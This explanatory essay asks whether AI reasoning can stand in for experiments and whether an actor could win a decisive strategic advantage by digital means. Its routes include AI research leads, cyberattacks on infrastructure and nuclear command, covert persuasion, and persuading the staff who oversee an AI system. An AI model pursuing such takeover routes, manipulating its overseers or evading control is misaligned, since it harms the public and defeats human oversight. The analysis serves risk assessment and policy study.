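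## Can better reasoning take the place of experiments?

SpaceX could afford to crash prototypes until one landed. Engineers who send a probe to Saturn get one attempt, so they work out far more in advance and fit the probe with instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, see such probes as evidence that people replace testing with thought when tests are expensive. They make this argument in the book's online supplement, under the title *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

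Engineers can send a probe to Saturn without a trial flight largely because physicists have known the laws of orbital motion for centuries. The engineers still test the probe's parts on the ground, in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables.

### Six ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds 1,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 1,000 times faster, because waiting for results would soon take up most of the time (Amdahl's law). But they argue that this wait can shrink too, because a fast thinker held up by tests will look for ways to need fewer tests or quicker ones. They list six such ways.

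| Method | What it saves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data | The whole test | Somebody having recorded the right data |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Time per test | An early sign that predicts the later result |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Time per test | Tests that go wrong for different reasons |
| Combine several tests in one | Tests and sometimes rounds | Being able to untangle the results |
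| Build apparatus that runs tests faster | Handling time | Time to build the apparatus |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Tests before building | A small number of possible outcomes |

Some of these methods are already in use. At Yale University, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms and collects the data. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that it does a week of human work in one night. The more ambitious examples in the supplement include a bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test. Such a bacterium could save a lot of time later, but developing it would take many rounds of experiments.

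Running many unreliable tests at once can give a reliable answer, but only if their errors are independent. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But if all 25 use a cell line that lacks the protein a drug acts on, they will all miss the drug's effect.

Building a device that works for every outcome gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. The device must work in two situations if there is one yes-or-no unknown, and in 1,024 if there are ten.

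### Ten tests for 1,000 samples

The same arithmetic helps a researcher when tests can be combined. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 soil samples, and exactly one contains a microbe that breaks down a certain plastic. It takes one day to test whether a piece of plastic has started to decay. Testing each sample separately would take 1,000 tests.

Instead, the biologist numbers the samples from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number as ten binary digits, each 0 or 1. The first test mixes a little soil from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second mixes soil from those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture contains soil from roughly half the samples. The biologist runs all ten tests on the same day.

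If the microbe is in sample 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, the plastic decays only in tests 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Those are the positions of the 1s, so the results give the sample's number in binary. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, which is just enough for 1,000 samples.

The biologist could also have found the sample by testing half of the samples, then half of whichever half contains the microbe, and so on. This method also uses ten tests, but it takes ten days because each test depends on the result of the one before. The pooled design runs all ten tests at once, which cuts the serial depth from ten to one.

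Pooling samples this way works only if mixing does not dilute the microbe too much to detect, the samples do not interfere with one another, and no test result is wrong. It also fails if two samples are active because, for example, samples 1 and 2 together would produce the same results as sample 3 alone. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so finding two active samples takes at least 19 tests, and practical designs need more. Extra tests can also guard against errors.

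Now suppose the microbe works so slowly that the plastic shows no change for three months. The pooled design still needs only ten tests, and because they run at the same time, the biologist gets the results in three months. Halving would take two and a half years, because its ten rounds have to run one after another. But the pooled design is no faster than testing all 1,000 samples separately at the same time, which would also take three months.

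No arrangement of samples can identify the active one in less than three months. The arrangement affects only how many tests and rounds the biologist needs, and even a single round takes three months. Before then, the plastic looks the same in every jar, so the biologist can't tell which sample is active.

To get an answer sooner, the biologist has to measure a surrogate, such as an enzyme that the microbe releases on the first day. If nobody has checked that the enzyme predicts decay, somebody has to wait the three months at least once to find out.

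### Einstein, the eclipse and the satellite clock

The best-known example in the supplement is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eight years passed before scientists tested the theory on new data. In their view, the wait did not slow science, because careful thinkers could already tell from existing data that the theory was right.

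Counting eight years from 1911 to 1919 is misleading, because Einstein had only part of the theory in 1911. That year he calculated that the sun should bend starlight passing its edge by 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) (Clifford Will, *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, 2014). In November 1915, with the full theory, he found that the figure should be twice as large. British astronomers measured the bending three and a half years later, during the eclipse of 29 May 1919.

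Einstein's correction to his prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight strengthens the case for reasoning, because he found the mistake by completing his theory, without a measurement. Rain had spoiled an attempt to measure the bending in Brazil in 1912, according to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019), and expeditions to Crimea in 1914 also failed. A good measurement on either occasion would have contradicted his original prediction.

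Einstein still relied on old measurements. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) points out that general relativity gave the right number without any adjustment.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that such data could have led an AI system to the theory. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that astronomers had already explained Mercury's orbit by a hidden planet, Vulcan, so an AI trained to reduce errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time. This is a fair point about inventing the theory, but a weaker one about judging it once somebody had proposed it. Einstein's explanation was already the better one in 1915, because astronomers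 could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the data and had searched for the planet without success.

New data could also mislead. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) quotes an astronomer's opinion that measurements from the 1918 eclipse definitely ruled out Einstein's value. Anyone who trusted those measurements more than the evidence from Mercury would have rejected a correct theory.

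Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore largely right about this case. Einstein spent about eight years developing the theory, so thinking took longer than testing. But the case was unusually favourable because the law was simple, precise data already existed and the theory had few serious rivals.

They also use satellite clocks as an example of building for more than one outcome. Relativity predicts that a clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 millionths of a second a day. According to the American Institute of Physics, physicists knew by the mid-1960s that relativity would affect such clocks. But some people involved still doubted it when NTS-2, the first satellite of the American GPS programme, went up in June 1977. Because of this doubt, engineers had built in a device that could correct the clock's rate after launch, as Neil Ashby explains in *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*.

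There was one clock, with Einstein's correction built in so that engineers could turn it on, although the supplement describes two clocks, one with the correction and one without. This design let the engineers launch without settling the argument, but they still needed a measurement. *GPS and relativity* reports that they ran the clock for about 20 days to measure its rate before they used the correction.

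In a short story, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that the video would not contain the necessary evidence. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a draught-free enclosure to measure such an attraction. As titotal grants, a real AI would start with far more than three frames. Today's systems have read about centuries of measurements, so what they can work out without new experiments depends on which answers those measurements contain.

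### What sped up the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that most of the mapping was done in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. They see this as an example of intelligent people working on what was slowing them down.

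Two years out of 15 is a modest saving. The fast progress near the end is more impressive, because it suggests that a team with the final methods could have done most of the job in a few years. But reading DNA is unusually easy to divide among laboratories. Each can read a stretch without waiting for another's results, so adding machines speeds up the work almost in proportion to their number.

Computers also replaced some of the laboratory work. Celera, a rival company, skipped much of the slow mapping by breaking the DNA into random fragments, reading them and using software to fit the overlapping ends together.

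But when the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, about 8% of the genome was still missing, much of it in long stretches where the same sequence repeats. A short fragment from such a stretch fits equally well in many places, so even perfect software could not have put all of these fragments in order. Biologists filled the gaps only in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

### A measurement nobody has made

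DeBardeleben makes the general argument that an "unmade measurement is unavailable to a model", however well the model reasons. He assumes that AI does every scientific task on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that such AI would also be better at choosing experiments and judging evidence, so neither would hold science back.

He describes a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but only two fit into the instruments' schedule.

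In this example, reasoning removes 99.6% of the candidates before anybody makes a sample. The schedule is crowded because there is too little equipment, and money can ease that shortage. But nobody learns whether either material survives until somebody exposes it to the heat or radiation.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that it is often unnecessary to make a measurement. Nobody has to drop a particular cup to know that it will fall. So DeBardeleben's point shows that some measurements are indispensable, but not how many. That depends on how often the existing data fit several answers that differ in important ways. If two theories fit everything known but predict different results for a new test, a perfect reasoner can design the test and judge which theory is more plausible, but it cannot know the result without running it.

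Physicists already have detailed candidates for a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. These include string theory and loop quantum gravity. The physicist in Science 2.0 argues that physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose one.

In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published another proposal, worked out with GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that his 83-page paper claims finite answers for calculations that normally give infinity. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had supplied the computing power, praised the perseverance behind it. But Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had caused, and Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. AI can produce more such theories and find contradictions in them. Reasoning could nearly settle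 which theory is right if only one turned out to be consistent, but if several are, physicists will need a measurement to choose between them.

### Steps that nobody can skip

Knowing the laws may not be enough either. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes nearly as much work as going through every step.

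One of Stephen Wolfram's examples is rule 30, which colours a grid of cells black or white, row by row. Each new cell's colour depends on the three cells above it. If the middle and right ones are both white, the new cell copies the left one. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour of the left one. The rule is simple, but the pattern that grows from a single black cell looks largely random. Wolfram holds that finding the colour of a cell in the millionth row requires computing the rows before it. He expects many natural processes to behave in the same way, and concludes that AI will never completely "solve" science.

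Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples to continue the patterns in a similar grid. It usually got the simple parts right and the complicated parts wrong. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Wolfram acknowledges that better AI could change his conclusions.

Even if he is right, irreducibility rules out only shortcuts. A computer programmed with the rules can still simulate each step, often faster than it happens in nature, as in weather forecasting. The argument favours experiments mainly where a simulation runs slower than reality, as it does for many chemical reactions, or where nobody knows the rules or the exact starting state.

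Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets of reducibility", meaning aspects that people can predict with little work, such as the orbits of the planets. Engineers can often stay within these pockets by choosing designs that are easy to predict, but doctors have to work with the human body as it is. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, adds that scientists usually cannot deduce where the pockets are and have to find them by experiment.

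### More researchers than a problem can use

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that dividing up research is a separate difficulty. Extra researchers help only if somebody can split the work among them and combine the results, since two teams that do the same research produce hardly more than one. Standard models of AI progress instead assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed.

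Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once.

In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts, the effort available and the effort that current tools can divide and coordinate. If AI gives a company the equivalent of a million researchers but its tools can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

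The effect of automating research depends on how fast experimental tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual predictions of explosive progress still hold. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

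This limit would remain even if chips were plentiful. Trammell considers running every possible experiment at once and picking the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to test. Pooled testing worked for the soil samples because there were only 1,000 possibilities.

Trammell gives several reasons why the limit in his model might be loose. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. AI systems may also get better at choosing what to try, which would reduce the number of rounds. His model limits the gains from adding researchers, but covers the gains from better researchers much less. But copies of one system tend to share blind spots. He suspects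 that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

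*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more optimistic model. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Trammell's ceiling could remain even after AI had taken over every task, so this result does not refute his.

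### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, is the best real test of these arguments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory could take years. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment, and a free database now holds more than 200 million of its predictions. At one month of laboratory work each, the whole set would have taken almost 17 million years of labour.

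AlphaFold got much of its information from data collected for other purposes. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. The system can therefore work out which parts lie close together by comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species. Biologists had stored those sequences for years but couldn't work out most of the shapes from them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

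But AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and put into a public archive since 1971. Physicists already knew the laws that govern folding, but simulations based on those laws alone took too long to predict most shapes. In Wolfram's terms, AlphaFold found a pocket of reducibility, but finding it took five decades of laboratory work. Its developers also needed new measurements to show that it worked. In 2020 they entered it in a competition whose organisers compared predictions with laboratory structures that the competitors had not seen.

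Laboratories kept measuring protein structures after AlphaFold 2 succeeded in predicting them. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. The first group submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, and the proteins they measured were less similar to those already known. This may be because a prediction makes it less risky to start on an unfamiliar protein.

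The study could not rule out that more productive researchers were quicker to adopt the tool, and it inferred use from citations, which is a rough method. It also did not count the experiments that biologists skipped because a prediction was good enough. Biologists probably no longer need to measure many ordinary proteins and have moved on to harder ones. The same researchers published only 2.5% more papers, so removing one bottleneck did not greatly speed up their work overall.

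### When reasoning works best

Known laws help because they turn a question about the world into a calculation. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for less than $3 each. A leading expert would need almost a day to solve one. The physicists marked several answers wrong and then discovered that the mistakes were theirs. The one problem Astra missed was ambiguously worded and required recovering an equation from a curve.

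AI systems do less well when they have to discover the laws. The British research agency ARIA built five imaginary worlds, each with about five rules unlike those of real science, and let AI agents explore them with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world. In the physics, genetics and ecology worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. Scores had risen sharply within six months, and newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect agent would have to run some experiments, because it could not have learned the rules from anything it had read.

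Three other features of a problem make it easier for reasoning to replace experiments: plenty of relevant data, a quick test or simulation that closely matches real conditions, and few steps that must be done one after another. The table compares four problems on all of these features.

| Problem | Known laws | Relevant data | Quick test with high fidelity | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a satellite clock | Yes | Plenty | Yes, clocks in aircraft | Low |
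| Finding the shape of a typical protein | Yes, but too slow to simulate | Plenty | Yes, AlphaFold | Low |
| Choosing a theory of quantum gravity | No | Almost none | None | Unknown |
| Finding a drug that slows human ageing | Only in part | Much, but mostly on other questions | None that anyone has confirmed | Probably high |

A problem can move up this table if someone collects more data on it. The protein archive grew slowly because biologists filled it one project at a time, but a well-funded organization could collect a similar data set by running thousands of measurements at once. One broad round of experiments might replace many narrow rounds that AI systems would otherwise need later. This would work well for tests that take days, but for human ageing even the first round would take years.

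## Could a decisive advantage be won by digital means alone?

An actor trying to overpower its rivals quickly would avoid slow problems like human ageing and look for an approach in which computers can do nearly all the work. The most likely candidates are cyberattacks, persuasion and a lead in AI research itself. Developing any of these takes little or no laboratory work, but the actor then has to use them against opponents who react, some of whom have nuclear weapons.

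### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has one if it could create a permanent world government with a single decision-maker and use it to dictate the future. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a narrower definition that is easier to apply. The actor must be able, on its own, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own, and it must plausibly be willing to do so.

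Pimpale includes willingness because a weapon that a government would never use gives it no power over others. An engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity could be decisive for a terrorist group, which might accept that outcome, but useless to a democracy, which would not. In the late 1940s, when the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not, some senior American officers wanted to attack before the Soviets caught up, but their government never attacked.

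By this standard, a cyberattack that blacks out a country for a month does not give the attacker a decisive advantage if the country then recovers and continues its own research.

Pimpale asks what materials each route needs, how long the actor must control the AI before the plan succeeds, and how others could counter it. The table adds two criteria, loop time and rehearsal, because experiments can also delay a plan.

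| Test | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| What materials does it need? | A computer, for a cyberattack | Enriched uranium, for a nuclear weapon |
| How long is the loop time during development? | Seconds, for a piece of code | Months, for a change to an advanced chip |
| Can the actor rehearse it? | A new aircraft can make test flights | Nobody can practise a surprise attack on a rival's submarines |
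| How soon does it take effect? | Within hours, for some cyberattacks | After years, for anything that needs a new factory |
| What can defenders do? | Nothing, if they notice too late | Hide, repair the damage or strike back |

### A lead in AI research

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working together, each doing first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall AI progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year. They think a state could use such a process to gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals.

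This route does well on the first three tests. It runs on chips the developer already has, though it is disputed whether a fixed stock of chips would slow it down. Most loop times range from seconds to a few months, and a developer can try out nearly everything in its own data centres except keeping control of the process. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages without risking disaster, since a single loss of control might be permanent.

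This route does worse on time to take effect, because a lead in research does not stop rivals from continuing their own. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival when AI makes its research ten times faster. In the six months before the rival reaches the same point, the company makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The gap in ability may then be enormous, but the rival's research also speeds up, and if both follow the same path, the rival is still only six months behind. It could be closer if it steals the company's methods.

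The company therefore has about six months to turn its lead into something that stops the rival. A new chip factory takes three to four years to build, which is too long, but a cyberattack or a persuasion campaign would be ready in time.

The length of the lead matters less if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days, as some early writers expected. Pimpale thinks this is unlikely because today's language models need long training runs. He expects the change to take months or years, with several projects going through it at about the same time, which makes a decisive advantage less likely.

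Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. The senior security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), often described adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared the problem to a feast in front of somebody whose jaw is wired shut. An actor could skip much of this delay by letting AI systems make the decisions, but it would then discover their mistakes during the operation.

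A company is also vulnerable to its own government, which can send police or soldiers into its data centres, so it would have to keep its plans secret until they had succeeded. A state can threaten its rivals openly and may never have to carry out the threat.

### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks need no special materials, and an attacker can often practise on a copy of the software the target uses. If an attempt on the copy fails, the attacker loses minutes and nobody notices. AI agents already have some of the necessary skill, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face.

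Defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws, and they have the advantage of having the original code and being able to search a new program before anyone else sees it. But after finding a flaw, they still have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get every user to install it. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes much more than it speeds up installation.

If a flaw in a web browser takes 30 days to find and fix, and most people install the update within five days, most users are protected within 35 days. If AI made finding and fixing the flaw 100 times faster, that would fall to just over five days. But a water plant with the same flaw might install updates only when it shuts down for maintenance, 180 days later. There, the same speedup would cut the total only from 210 days to just over 180. An attacker whose work also became 100 times faster would have little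 time to exploit the flaw in the browser but nearly as much time as before in the plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that critical infrastructure often runs for years, and sometimes decades, with unrepaired flaws. Some systems cannot be shut down for an update, some depend on old software that other equipment requires, and some come from companies that no longer exist. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI favours attackers in this area, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

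Defence can therefore keep up where updates are quick, but not where equipment is old. The delay is mostly due to money and organisation. Owners could shut systems down for updates more often, replace old ones or disconnect them from outside networks, none of which requires a discovery. Doing this across a whole country would still take years, so many systems would be unprotected if attackers suddenly became much more capable.

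A cyberattack has never disabled an entire society. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that this did not happen even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons. He also argues that AI would have no reliable way into systems with no outside connection. But people planned these past attacks, and a far more capable attacker might do better.

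Isolation can fail too. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that was cut off from the internet. But its makers reportedly had to test it first on real centrifuges of the same type, so even this digital weapon depended on physical experiments. The attack also only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

A cyberattack usually becomes less effective once the attacker has used it. The victims look for the way in, close it, restore their data and disconnect whatever they can. To permanently stop a rival from developing technology, the attacker would have to keep succeeding against people who now expect attacks. Some damage would last longer, since large electrical transformers can take years to replace.

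Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure as an example of "subnuclear dominance". Such a weapon would give its owner great power over most of the world, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, a cyberattack of this kind followed by an invasion might be decisive.

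### Persuasion

An actor that could talk anyone into anything would not need weapons to win a decisive advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used almost 19,000 conversations to test how close AI has come to this. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

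The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and AI moved opinions by 12.9 points more. In a later round, 43 of the debaters first practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than AI did.

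AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

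AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Persuasion has a very short loop time if the measure is a rating straight after the conversation. A developer can test thousands of arguments on paid volunteers in a day and keep the best. But this is a low-fidelity test of lasting persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. To find arguments that still work after ten months, a developer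 has to wait that long for the results of each test.

The volunteers had also agreed to sit through an argument, which most people never do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a method that does not require this agreement. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

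Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 21. (The 21 points are not comparable with the 12.9 in the other study, which used a scale from 0 to 100.)

The covert chatbot probably did so badly because it could use little of what makes AI persuasive. It had to wait for the subject to come up, and it could hardly present dozens of facts supporting one side without revealing its purpose. The experiment covered only one policy for two months. A chatbot that people trust for years might have more influence, but testing that would take years.

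Reaching people is also expensive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, against $100 for traditional campaigning. AI's arguments cost almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to find voters and get them to listen, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

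*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) found no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in experiments had carried over to the outside world. Successful covert campaigns would be hard to spot, so this is weak evidence that none exist, but it is better evidence against very large effects, which would show up in polls and elections.

A shift of one point can decide a close election, and an AI company or a foreign state might gain a friendly government that way, but the winner would still face every other country. Persuading a few powerful people, such as generals or the staff who oversee an AI system, might be more useful for gaining a decisive advantage. Weisiger doubts that any wording could convince officials or soldiers to act against their core interests, and expects people who suspect AI propaganda to become more stubborn. Neither experiment tested this. An actor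 could practise on volunteers but not on the officials themselves, who can consult colleagues and may expose the plan if the first attempt fails.

### Why nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that nuclear weapons limit what a country can gain from any lead in AI. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack can refuse demands that threaten its survival, however far behind it is in other ways. For example, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they can hardly force it to do anything it strongly opposes.

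To remove this obstacle, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, shoot down any that survive, or block the launch order. The first two require sensors, missiles and interceptors. Only an attack on the command system could be mostly digital, and Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess.

Nuclear states have prepared for attacks meant to stop them from retaliating. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that their commanders open if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough to help with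 other attacks, but the attacker could not be sure of preventing it.

The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real command system, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a model instead. The model can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real system, and nuclear command systems are among a state's best-guarded secrets.

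This is an extreme experimental bottleneck. Researchers in most fields can get a test result if they wait, but here the only highly realistic test is the attack itself. The table shows how much evidence the attacker would want, assuming that the rival has 300 nuclear weapons and that the attack has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives | Faultless trials needed to be 95% sure of this rate |
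|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | About 60 |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | About 30,000 |

The attacker can test some parts separately, such as a missile on a test range, but cannot test the whole attack. In practice, failures would also be correlated. One overlooked submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, and one wrong assumption about a network could make the malware fail everywhere at once.

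80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview summary, considers an attack that destroys 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal. The remaining 5% could still do terrible damage to the United States, so most leaders would not risk an attack without complete certainty. A president would also have to trust an AI system's information about where every weapon was.

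If nobody has collected the facts about a secret network, better reasoning cannot supply them. Spies can collect some, and AI-assisted hacking would help. But unlike chemists, attackers are studying something that an opponent can alter to thwart them. The defender can change its software, move its launchers or add another radio link the next day, making the attacker's information out of date.

Some strategists think an attacker can benefit without complete success. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By this reasoning, an AI system that raised the success rate from 50% to 95% would make American threats more believable. It would be decisive only for a leader who was willing, or was believed to be willing, to lose several cities.

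### Could a large enough lead overcome deterrence?

The answer depends largely on whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI improves. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a period in which a rival's weapons are vulnerable. Their most worrying example is purely digital. A state could suddenly become much better at finding mobile missile launchers in the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. Other countries could make their launchers harder to find with simple measures such as nets over roads, decoys and faster driving, but they might not notice the breakthrough in time.

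In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has always prevented a reliable first strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side that relies on interceptors must spend ten times as much as its rival. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. If the leading country alone had such AI, its interceptors could become cheaper than its rivals' missiles.

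Judging by the numbers, this would be difficult. A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, whereas Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor needs a hundredfold cut. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total spending would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall three- to fivefold.

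Pimpale gives one reason why digital means alone might be enough. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for development and qualification tests. But AI can do the paperwork for these tests more easily than it can replace them.

Enough interceptors would also make it less of a problem that a first strike can't be rehearsed, because the strike would no longer have to be perfect. Some of the problem would remain, since nobody could test the interceptors against a real attack by hundreds of missiles and decoys.

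If Pimpale is right, a large AI lead could defeat deterrence, but not by digital means alone. The leader would have to build and launch large numbers of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones. Rivals would see much of this and could respond by building more missiles and submarines, though he warns that the leader might counter these for less than they cost to build.

### Would rivals attack first?

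Rivals who expect to lose such a race have a reason to stop it early. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that these rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one state a monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs, then openly attack its data centres with malware and, as a last resort, missiles.

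Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and could cost as much as several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during those extra years.

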